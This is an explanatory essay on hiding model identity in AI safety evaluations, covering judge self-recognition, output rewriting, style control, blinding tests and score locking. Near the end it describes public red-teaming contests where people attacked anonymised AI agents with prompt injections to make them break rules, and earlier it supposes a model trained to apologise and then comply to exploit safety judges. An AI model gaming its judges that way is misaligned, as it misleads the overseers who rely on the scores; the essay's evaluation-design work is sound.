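A few labelled examples can make a model much better at recognising which model wrote a text. Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify which of four listed models had written each of a set of political analyses. It was right 70.4% of the time without labelled examples and 99.6% with 40 of them. An evaluator who puts named sample answers in a judge's prompt may therefore be teaching the judge to recognise the models. However, Llama 3.3 70B was right only 38.7% of the time even with examples.

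Dietrich suggests that Claude did better than Llama partly because it recognised its own writing. The results don't support this very well, because without examples Claude correctly identified 96.9% of Gemini's analyses but only 79.1% of its own. It may be better at the task in general.

People seem to be much worse than classifiers at telling models apart. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and his colleagues were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to distinguish two models, where guessing would give 50%. Their classifier was at least 97% accurate on every pair of the five chat models. The university doesn't say how many texts the researchers tried. They were AI researchers, not safety graders, and someone who reads hundreds of transcripts or studies a list of each model's habits might do better. Evaluators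 still shouldn't assume that human graders without a classifier are blind, because one conspicuous phrase may be enough to identify a model.

### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess can bias a score as much as a right one, because graders react to the model they think they are reading. AI judges did this when Saraf and colleagues put false names on blog posts. Random wrong guesses mostly add noise to the scores. Consistently mistaking one model for another is worse, because the first model's scores then reflect the second model's reputation.

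The three strongest judges in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. If believing that an answer came from Claude lowered a judge's harm score by 0.6 points, Kimi K3's average would fall by at least 0.53 points, almost as much as Claude's own. Kimi K3 would then look safer than an equally harmful model that nobody mistook for Claude.

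Kimi K3's texts may really resemble Claude's. The judges noticed the same dry wit in both, and Anthropic has reported that Moonshot used Claude's outputs to train its models, a practice known as distillation. Such training can make models harder to tell apart. After Sun and colleagues trained two open models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

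But a judge unfamiliar with a model may name a more familiar one, so a mistaken attribution doesn't prove distillation. Desai and colleagues found few of Claude's distinctive traits in most of the other open-model texts that the judges attributed to it. Classifiers make similar errors when the correct model isn't among their options. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's.

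People made a similar mistake with Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter on March 11, 2026. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s* reports that many users suspected it was V4, the next model expected from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hunter Alpha's answers described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Its size and the amount of text it could process also matched press reports about V4. When Reuters asked the model who had made it, it declined to answer.

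A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. Anyone who had assessed the model believing the rumour that it came from DeepSeek would have judged Xiaomi's work by DeepSeek's reputation, even though no developer was named.

The clues that misled people were consistent with DeepSeek but not unique to it. TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Twórca ujawnia kulisy projektu* quotes an engineer who thought the model's style of reasoning was probably the strongest signal, because it is hard to disguise. The similarity may have been real, since the head of Xiaomi's AI team, Luo Fuli, had previously worked at DeepSeek. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, examined how the model handled tokens and signs of its internal design, and correctly concluded that it probably wasn't DeepSeek V4.

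## How to hide a model's identity without hiding its behaviour

Evaluators can easily delete a model's name, but hiding its style is harder. If a model ends every answer with a warning, graders may learn to recognise it by that habit, but removing the warning may also remove what makes the answer safe.

### The procedure, step by step

Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, divides a blind comparison into five phases: generating the answers, anonymising and shuffling them, ranking them, restoring the names and adding up the scores. Five models ranked one another's answers to 25 prompts, five of which tested safety. A safety evaluation needs a few more precautions, and the full procedure would go roughly like this:

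1. The evaluator fixes the exact version of each model, its settings, the number of attempts per request and the scoring rubric.
2. Someone who will not grade runs every model on the same requests and stores the original outputs.
3. That person gives each output a random code and hands the list linking codes to models to the key holder.
4. A program removes names and metadata from copies of the outputs.
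5. Each grader receives the copies in a different random order and under different codes.
6. The graders lock their scores.
7. The key holder releases the list, and the evaluator calculates each model's results.

Fixing the version matters because a developer can update a model without changing its name. Khan used the latest version of each model available at the time and ran the whole comparison five times. If a developer had updated its model between runs, the results would have mixed two versions under one name.

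Khan also left out any answer that a model failed to produce, and acknowledges that this may bias the results. The bias could be serious in a safety test, because a blank output may mean that the developer's filter blocked a dangerous request, and dropping it would remove one of that model's safest results. The grader should see "no output" instead.

The code name for each model should change from one output to the next, because evaluators could soon form expectations about a model that was always called "Model K".

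The order of the answers strongly affects some AI judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 judges pick the safer of two answers. Swapping the order moved a model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points, with the largest shift for Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator can swap the order in half of the pairs, as *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does in a test of general helpfulness. This evens out the effect over the whole comparison, but each verdict still depends on the order the judge saw. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it shows which verdicts change with the order.

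### Locking the scores

A grader who scores blind could still change a score after seeing the models' names. To prevent this, Pardasani and Singh propose a *commit-and-reveal* protocol. It relies on a hash, a fixed-length string calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data.

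Suppose a grader gives an output a harm score of 3. The grader's software adds a long random string, called a salt, to the score and publishes a hash of the result. The grader learns the model's name only after the hash is published, and then publishes the score and the salt so that anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Without the salt, scores from 1 to 5 would have only five possible hashes, so anyone could discover the score early by trying all five.

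A matching hash proves that the grader didn't change the score after committing to it, but not that the grader was blind. If someone had privately told the grader which model it was scoring, every hash would still match. Pardasani and Singh therefore go too far when they say the protocol distinguishes genuinely blind evaluation from later claims of blindness, though they do acknowledge that a grader could infer which model wrote a response from its style.

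A hash of the score does not prevent two other kinds of cheating. An evaluator could run an AI judge ten times, commit to all ten scores and later open only the most convenient one, unless the rules require them to open every commitment. Someone could also swap two models on the code list after seeing the scores. The key holder can prevent this swap by publishing a hash of the list, and another of the outputs, before grading starts.

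Pardasani and Singh record the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard for any one participant to alter. Their demonstration used Anvil, software that runs a test blockchain on one's own computer, so it shows that the mechanism works but gives outsiders no independent record. If everyone involved trusts one outside organisation, emailing it the hashes would serve the same purpose.

### Rewriting the outputs

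After removing the models' names, the evaluator has to decide what to do about style. The easiest option is to leave it alone, as OpenAI did in GDPval, and accept that graders will sometimes recognise a model. The evaluator could instead rewrite the outputs to look alike, or adjust the scores for style afterwards.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested rewriting on reading comprehension questions. Two models each chose an answer and explained it, and one of them then judged which answer was right. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, then asked the judge for its verdict again.

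This small change made the judges more likely to accept their rival's answer when it was right. The table gives results for four of the judges, in per cent. "Correct verdicts" covers only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, two words changed | Recognised own answer, original | Recognised own answer, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
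| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement mainly to weaker self-recognition. The results from these four judges only weakly support this, since Mistral Small improved the most although it hardly ever recognised its own answers even before the edits. But judges reacted much less to the same edits when the answer came from another model, so the edits do seem to change how a judge reads its own text. The text may have become less familiar to the judge, which would fit the perplexity explanation of self-preference.

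A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When each judge paraphrased its rival's answer to put both in its own style, it became better at identifying its own answer and favoured its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge with no stylistic clues goes by which answer it agrees with. Rewriting cannot remove that preference without changing what the answer says.

Even the two-word edit lowered DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy by 2.8 points, because the model also rejected more of its own correct answers. Thirty people who compared 500 answers with their edited versions noticed no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's answer and did not test what happens when both answers in a pair change. A fair safety comparison would have to edit every model's answers.

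They had more success with computer code, where restyling a program usually made judges more accurate. They could also check that each restyled program still gave the same output as the original, and discarded the 2% that didn't. A safety evaluator can't check a rewritten transcript this way, because a transcript can't be run.

A rewrite can preserve the topic and facts of a text while changing how certain it sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this problem in language models told to keep the meaning. It contrasts the claim that someone "might have committed fraud" with the claim that she definitely did. A grader checking a model's honesty needs to know which claim the model wrote.

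### What a rewrite can delete

Suppose two models, M and N, each answer 200 harmful requests. One request asks how to disable a building's fire alarm. M replies:

> I won't explain how to disable it. Some alarms may have a service mode, but I don't know whether yours does, and tampering with it could kill someone. If it keeps going off by mistake, I suggest calling the company that maintains it.

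This is a partial refusal. M mentions one general fact but declines to give instructions, says it is unsure, warns of the danger and suggests a safe alternative. An evaluator who wants to hide M's distinctive caution asks another model to rewrite the answer in a neutral, concise style, and it produces this:

> Fire alarms have a service mode that can stop them sounding.

The rewritten answer reads like the start of a set of instructions. Under one grading prompt in *Safety Mid-Training*, a response passes if it refuses, redirects the user or stays too vague to help. M's original reply does all three. A grader might still pass the rewritten version for being vague, but it has lost the refusal and the redirection.

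The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen over all 200 requests if graders failed four out of five partial refusals after the rewrite.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals | 130 | 130 |
| Partial refusals | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 60 |
| Failure rate, original outputs | 10% | 30% |
| Failure rate, rewritten outputs | 30% | 34% |

The evaluator treated both models identically, but the rewrite added 40 failures to M's total and only 8 to N's, because M made more partial refusals. This shrank a clear 20-point difference to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 200 requests per model. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the two models were about equally safe.

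### What may be removed

A workable rule is to remove a feature only if two outputs that differed in nothing else would deserve the same score under the rubric. If there is any doubt, the feature should stay. Applied to common clues, the rule gives these results:

| Feature | Treatment |
|---|---|
| File names, author fields, server details | Delete |
| The model's or developer's name for itself | Replace with the same neutral word in every output |
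| Curly or straight quotation marks | Standardise, except in code |
| Headings, bold text, lists | Usually leave |
| Refusals, apologies, warnings, hedges | Leave |
| Invented sources, faulty files, blank outputs | Leave |

Whether to remove a feature that could identify the model depends on the rubric. The grading prompt in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has separate scores for whether a response refuses, explains itself and gives enough warnings. If an evaluator removes the warnings, the judge can't score them. Headings and bold text are harder to decide on, because they reveal a lot about which model wrote the answer, but bold text can also make a warning easier to notice.

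Evaluators can remove their own text more freely than the model's, because doing so leaves the model's response intact. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), some requests began with an introduction telling the model that it was in a safety evaluation. The researchers removed this introduction before showing the request and response to the judge, so that it could not influence the verdict.

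Khan went further than this rule allows by asking every model for plain text and encouraging short answers, then stripping stylistic markers where possible. Khan concedes that standardising the answers may introduce bias. To keep its answer short, a model might leave out a warning it would normally give, and the grader would then be judging behaviour that the instruction had changed.

Leaving apologies in may lead the grader to mistake politeness for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made copies of answers that differed only in opening with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic copy safer than the original. Improving the rubric is a safer remedy than deleting the apologies. Another grading prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines and withholds the content. To apply that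 definition, the judge has to see both the apology and whatever follows it.

For the edits that remain, an ordinary find-and-replace program is better than a language model because the evaluator can check exactly what it changed. The evaluator can also have graders score a sample of outputs in both original and edited form. If the two sets of scores differ by more than graders usually vary when scoring the same text, the edit has probably removed something that mattered, or the originals contained a clue that affected the scores. Someone would have to read those cases to find out which.

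### Adjusting for style afterwards

Style control leaves the outputs alone and changes the calculation. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns pairwise votes into strengths:

logit P(A beats B) = strength A − strength B + *g*(style A − style B).

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The function *g* converts differences in style, such as extra length or more bold text, into an expected advantage, usually by multiplying each difference by a coefficient and adding the results.

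Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted this kind of model to 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena in which people choose between two anonymous answers. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. The coefficient for bold is therefore log(1.19), or about 0.17.

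Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answers always have two standard deviations more bold text. The logit of 60% is 0.41, and bold text accounts for 2 × 0.17 = 0.35 of it (rounding up slightly). That leaves a difference in strength of 0.06, so we would expect A to win only about 51% of votes if both models used the same amount of bold text. The software estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, and can separate them because a model's use of bold text varies between answers.

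*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, and it uses the same general approach. It measures each answer's length and counts its headings, list items and bold passages. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so answers of 600 and 400 tokens have a length difference of 0.2 (200 divided by 1,000). It then puts the differences on a common scale.

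Adjusting the scores doesn't hide the model's identity, and it corrects only for features that evaluators have counted. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), AI judges' preference for their own model family did not shrink after adjustments for quality and general similarity of style (the coefficient went from 0.270 to 0.301). However, the style measure was broad and did not count lists or hedges separately.

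Evaluators also can't easily tell whether the adjustment has removed a bias or part of a model's real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer, but only 20% when 2,000 tokens shorter. Voters may like length itself, or the longer answers may have been more complete.

When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well as formatting, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. An adjustment that removed only bias should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, but its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Only 38 models appeared in both the ranking and the index, so the drop doesn't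 show that the adjustment made the ranking worse, but it gives no reason to think the adjustment helped. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

The choice of features matters even more for safety. Full instructions for a cyberattack will usually be longer than a vague outline, and more harmful because of what the extra text contains. Adjusting for length could treat some of that harm as style. Before adjusting for a feature, an evaluator should apply the same test as for deleting it.

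### Does style change the ranking?

Style may not matter much to the final order of the models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked models on five benchmarks with known correct answers, using the verdicts of AI judges that compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct ones. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rankings on four of the five benchmarks had a correlation above 0.9 with the models' true accuracy. On those four, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

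The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, was much harder for this judge, which answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly. There, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked answers as right or wrong one at a time.

Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family made little difference to the rankings. This is surprising, because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose by correctness. Remeli and Hardt found that some superficial features were still signs of the better model. For example, weaker models more often kept writing after their final answer and repeated themselves, which judges disliked.

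In a direct test, adding repetition to one of two answers cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

This is good evidence for leaving style alone in tests with known answers. The comparison prompt didn't include the models' names, so this isn't evidence for showing them to graders.

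The result may not carry over to safety. When one answer is right and the other wrong, a judge can rely on that difference and ignore superficial clues, but it often has nothing as firm to rely on when deciding which of two borderline answers is more harmful. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its safety win rate by up to 15 points, while making the answers longer without changing their meaning changed it by less than 2.5. Style control that adjusts for length but not apologies would have missed the larger effect. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to fool.

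Apologies could also help a judge the way repetition did. Models that apologise more probably refuse more, so a judge that likes apologies may often favour the safer model for a poor reason. This would stop working if a developer trained a model to apologise and then comply. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that had learned to exploit their judges.

Their models also differed widely in ability, from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Opus 4, whereas safety evaluators often compare leading models whose failure rates may be only a few points apart. Safety evaluators may also need to know whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, and even a correct ranking doesn't show that. If a judge overlooks the same harmful content in every model's answers, the ranking may be right even though every model is over the limit.

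## How to test whether the blinding worked

After the graders have locked their scores, the evaluator can use a *guess test* to check whether they recognised the models. Each grader looks again at a sample of the outputs and, for each one, names the model that wrote it or answers "don't know". The grader also gives a reason, such as "it calls itself Grok" or "only this model would give instructions". The key holder releases the code list once the guesses are in.

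The method comes from medicine, where researchers ask patients or doctors to guess who received the drug and who received the placebo. It is uncommon even there. According to *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021), between 2% and 24% of trials report how well their blinding worked.

### From guesses to a number

Suppose a comparison involves two models, and graders guess the author of 100 outputs that all came from one of them. They name the right model 60 times and the wrong one 20 times, and say "don't know" 20 times. Bang's blinding index, published in 2004, is

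(correct − incorrect) / all answers = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40.

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Random guesses between two models give about 0. For example, graders might recognise 40 of 100 outputs and have no idea about the other 60. If they guessed right on 20 of those 60, guessed wrong on 20 and declined to guess on 20, they would score 0.40.

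Researchers often consider blinding successful if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or more leniently between −0.3 and 0.3. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call these cutoffs ad hoc and recommend paying more attention to the estimate and its confidence interval. Here the 95% interval would be about 0.24 to 0.56, and it would be wider if the 100 guesses came from only a few graders.

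The evaluator needs the index for every model, because graders may have a favourite guess. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives an example from an acupuncture trial. Patients who received real acupuncture guessed "acupuncture" rather than "sham" by 33 to 11, an index of 0.50. Those who received the sham treatment also guessed "acupuncture", by 36 to 9, an index of −0.60. Patients in both groups mostly gave the same answer, so the first figure does not show on its own that the blinding failed. Similarly, graders who answered "Claude" every time would score 1 on Claude's outputs and −1 on its rival's without recognising either.

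Bang's index doesn't work well with more than two models. Random guesses among five models are right 20% of the time and wrong 80% of the time, which gives −0.60 instead of 0. A better measure for several models is the chance-corrected rate:

(share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

If graders name the right model 44% of the time when five models appear equally often, the rate is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.30, the same as for someone who recognised 30% of the outputs and guessed at random on the rest. The evaluator can count each "don't know" answer as a fifth of a correct answer, which is the average score for a random guess. With two models, each "don't know" counts as half, and the formula gives the same result as Bang's index.

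A person who answers "don't know" may still have a suspicion. In a surgical trial with 26 participants, *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* replaced these answers with forced guesses. Bang's index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 people, so a few answers were enough to cause these changes. Still, the changes show why an evaluator should record both the first answer and a forced guess.

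### The few AI evaluations that asked

Guess tests are rare in AI evaluation. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* rated the safety of chatbots' answers about a blood disorder. Like OpenAI's GDPval, it only acknowledges that graders might have recognised some models. The thrombocytopenia study gave each model the same code letter across all 40 questions, which would have made recognition easier. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* reports that no evaluator mentioned recognising a model. That is weaker evidence than a guess test, because evaluators may not volunteer a suspicion.

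Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, tested whether raters could guess which model wrote an answer. Three orthodontists scored 312 answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six qualities, including safety. Each then saw 30 of the answers again and named the model or said "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, which gives chance-corrected rates of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20.

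Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the blinding held, but their test was too small to be sure. With 42% of 30 guesses correct, the true rate could be from about 26% to 60%. On the other hand, their chance rate of 33% is probably too low. They excluded 48 of Gemini's Turkish answers because the text broke off partway, which left 120 answers each from Claude and GPT-4o but only 72 from Gemini. Someone who answered "Claude" every time would have been right about 38% of the time, so the orthodontists may have been doing little more than guessing.

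In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues had five models answer questions about mouth cancer, with and without access to the German treatment guideline. The answers written with access often cited the guideline, so the researchers deleted the citations before three clinical experts scored the text. The experts then guessed which answers had used the guideline, and 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses were right. They were guessing whether a model had used the guideline, not which company's model wrote the answer, but the result shows how badly blinding can fail even after researchers remove the most obvious clue.

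Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the experts recognized the answers written with the guideline because they were better supported and more complete. Length may also have helped, since answers averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it. After the blinding failed, the researchers gave most weight to measures calculated from the system's logs, such as whether the passages an answer cited were ones the model had been given. An AI judge that also wasn't told which answers had used the guideline scored the improvement in accuracy at 0.64 points, close to the experts' 0.61. Vollmer and colleagues rightly point out that this agreement doesn't rule out bias in the experts' ratings, because the judge may have had the same bias.

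In other AI studies, readers judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Confidence without consensus*, reviewers of urology abstracts identified 62.4% of the human ones but only 40.0% of Claude's, mistaking the rest for human work. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants were right about 56.1% of therapists' responses and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. These results don't show whether readers can tell one model from another.

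### When a correct guess proves little

The main objection to guess tests is that a correct guess may come from a real difference in results. Sackett (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, explains why his team stopped asking doctors at the end of a trial which drug each patient had taken. In an early stroke trial with four regimens, chance alone would have made 25% of the guesses right. According to Webster and colleagues, the doctors expected a drug called sulfinpyrazone to work best, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. The guesses partly reflected the doctors' expectations, so they were poor evidence of whether the blinding had failed.

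*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly results can influence participants' guesses about which treatment they received. The survey covered women who had received either a minor procedure on the womb, intended to help them conceive, or a sham version. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but among the women asked at the end, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant guessed that they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant.

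A safety grader can also infer which model wrote an answer from the behavior being graded. Suppose the grader knows that one of two models often helps with cyberattacks, reads an answer containing working attack code and correctly names that model. The answer deserves a high harm score whichever model wrote it, so the correct guess doesn't show that the name biased the score. Webster and colleagues quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who makes the equivalent point about medicine that a successful blind trial should lead to "unblinding through efficacy".

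But a grader who recognised a model for a good reason can still be biased by its name. After deciding which model wrote the attack code, the grader may judge an ambiguous passage in the same answer more harshly. Webster and colleagues also argue that mistaken beliefs can distort a result if they are more common in one group than the other. The evaluator should therefore record which model the graders named for each output and whether they were right.

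CONSORT, the main reporting standard for medical trials, recommended in 2001 that researchers report how well blinding had worked, but later versions dropped this recommendation. Webster and colleagues think critics dismissed tests of blinding too quickly. They suggest that researchers report any results they have and ask people why they guessed as they did.

### Telling style from behaviour

Patients in a drug trial may guess that they have the real drug because they notice a side effect, such as a dry mouth, or because they feel better, which may be a benefit of the treatment. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 26 people on placebo guessed correctly, and 20 of them cited a lack of improvement, either alone or together with few or no side effects. Their guesses are poor evidence that the pills themselves revealed the treatment.

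If a grader guesses which model wrote a response because "it uses curly quotation marks", that points to an identity leak the evaluator could fix. A reason such as "it explained how to make the weapon" points instead to the behaviour under test. Graders may not know their real reasons, though, and AI judges' explanations are particularly unreliable because they seldom mention a label that changed the verdict.

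The evaluator can also ask graders to guess the model before they score a subset of outputs. The grader's own harm score then can't influence the guess, although a dangerous answer still can. The test is better if it includes harmless requests, such as requests for recipes, because a grader who recognises a model from those answers can't be relying on its safety failures. Asking early may encourage graders to look for clues, so the main comparison should exclude these graders' scores.

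Lensen and colleagues randomly assigned women to guess their treatment either soon after the procedure or at the end of the trial. Among those who received the real procedure, Bang's index was 0.60 for the early guesses. Nobody could yet know whether these women were pregnant, so pregnancy can't explain the result. They could probably tell from the procedure itself, since they rated its pain at 4.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 in the sham group.

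Dropping the graders who guessed the model correctly, or only the outputs they identified, would introduce a new bias. Suppose model P gives 30 unsafe answers out of 100 and model Q gives 10. Graders correctly attribute 24 of P's unsafe answers and 14 of its safe ones. For Q, they correctly attribute 20 safe answers and no unsafe ones. Dropping these outputs lowers P's failure rate from 30% to about 10% and raises Q's from 10% to 12.5%. The large real difference between the models disappears because graders recognised P largely by its unsafe answers.

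A vitamin C trial that Webster and colleagues describe shows the same difficulty. Vitamin C seemed to help with colds, but the benefit disappeared among participants who hadn't worked out whether they were taking it or the placebo. Bias is a plausible explanation, because the vitamin C tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet. But if vitamin C had worked, the people it helped most might also have been the most likely to guess correctly, and leaving them out would have hidden a real benefit.

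Evaluators can also ask an AI judge to guess which model it is judging, preferably in a separate session so that the question can't affect its scoring. However, a judge that names a model when asked may not have identified it while scoring.

### One model under two codes

A stronger check is to enter one model as two models without telling the graders. Both entries use the same version and settings, so they have the same true failure rate. If the procedure is unbiased, their scores should differ only by chance, and in pairwise comparisons each should win about half of the votes that aren't ties. If the true failure rate is 10% and each entry is tested on 200 requests, the two measured rates should usually be within about six percentage points of each other. A much larger gap would suggest a fault, such as sending most of one entry's outputs to a stricter grader.

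*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a check of this kind on Chatbot Arena. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the platform they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is not evidence of bias, but it shows that chance alone can separate two models by several places on a leaderboard.

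The check also shows how much two models' scores must differ before the difference is more than noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured this noise by running each model twice on the same day. Most pairs of different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points in how they scored US presidents' actions. Two settings of Claude Opus differed by only 0.38 points, about as much as each setting differed between its own two runs, so that gap may not reflect any real disagreement.

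The two entries must be exact copies. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. So if a developer updated the model between the two runs, a small change could look like a flaw in the grading.

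This check can't detect favouritism towards a recognised model. If graders recognise both entries as Claude's and favour Claude, both scores will rise equally and the gap will stay near zero.

### Names assigned at random

The evaluator can measure the label effect directly by giving graders a separate subset of transcripts with randomly assigned model names. A transcript labelled "Gemini" is then no more likely to come from Gemini than one labelled "Claude". If the names have no effect, the average scores under each name should differ only by chance. With 100 transcripts per name and a standard deviation of one point in the harm scores, two averages should usually be within about 0.3 points of each other.

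Researchers have run false-label experiments on AI judges. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a related design with people, varying both the model and how it was presented, and concluded that users' ratings reflected expectations more than performance. In a safety evaluation that used false labels, the graders would need an explanation afterwards, and the scores they gave under those labels should not count towards the models' results.

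A result near zero could also mean that the graders didn't believe the labels. A grader who recognises Claude's style may ignore a label that says "Gemini". A null result is therefore more convincing if a guess test has shown that the graders rarely recognise the models.

The two tests together give a rough estimate of the bias left in the blind scores. Suppose that showing graders a developer's name lowers the harm score by 0.6 points and that, judging by the guess test, graders recognise 30% of that developer's outputs. If recognising a model has the same effect as seeing its name, and wrong guesses don't favour any model, the remaining bias is about 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 points. That could reverse the order of two models 0.1 points apart, but not of two models a full point apart.

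## Which steps of a safety evaluation are blinded in practice

Evaluators choose tests, probe the model, grade the transcripts, interpret the scores and publish them, and knowing the model's name could influence any of these steps. The clearest examples of hiding the name come from public contests in which people compete to make AI models misbehave. At most other steps, evaluators know which model they are testing, or they hide something else, such as the test questions in Google DeepMind's pilot.

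### Choosing the tests

Evaluators who know which model they will test can choose tests that it is likely to pass or fail. If they have read that one model gives in to flattery, they might add ten flattery tests and make it look worse than a rival with a different weakness. They could prevent this by hiding the model's name until the tests are final, or by finalizing the tests before they receive the model.

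The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, takes the second approach. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes a form of preregistration. Staff document, review and approve their experiments before setting up the model. They also draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make.

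The plan limits how far staff can tailor a test to a model, but it leaves them some discretion. They tune the final prompts and settings once they have access to the model. A surprising result in the quick automated tests also leads to slower, more thorough ones. A team that expected trouble from a particular developer's model might work harder on the prompts, which would make it more likely to trigger the thorough tests.

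Developers sometimes help write the tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests for attacking AI agents. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios for it with the UK institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, all four of which had models in the contest. There is no sign that any company steered the scenarios towards its own model's strengths. But Gray Swan hid the models' names only from the attackers, and that would not have stopped a company from doing so.

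### Probing in public contests

An early contest of this kind, at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, had 2,244 people test language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes the conversations as "not labeled by vendor". That phrase describes the data the analysts received. The hackers may have seen the models' names, so it isn't good evidence that the probing was blind.

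The missing labels may still have made it harder to favour particular models, which mattered because some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, and both companies had supplied models. But the organisers also say the missing labels made the analysis harder, and they studied the eight models as a group. Ranking the models would have been unfair anyway, because some were research models with little safety training and others were complete systems with extra safety filters.

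A contest that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, provides better evidence of blinding. Its sponsors included the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked "anonymized AI agents" built on 22 models. The agents had simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records, and the attackers tried to make them break their rules. In about 1.8 million attempts, they succeeded more than 62,000 times. Many attacks took place in an ordinary chat, so an attacker could have asked the agent which model it was.

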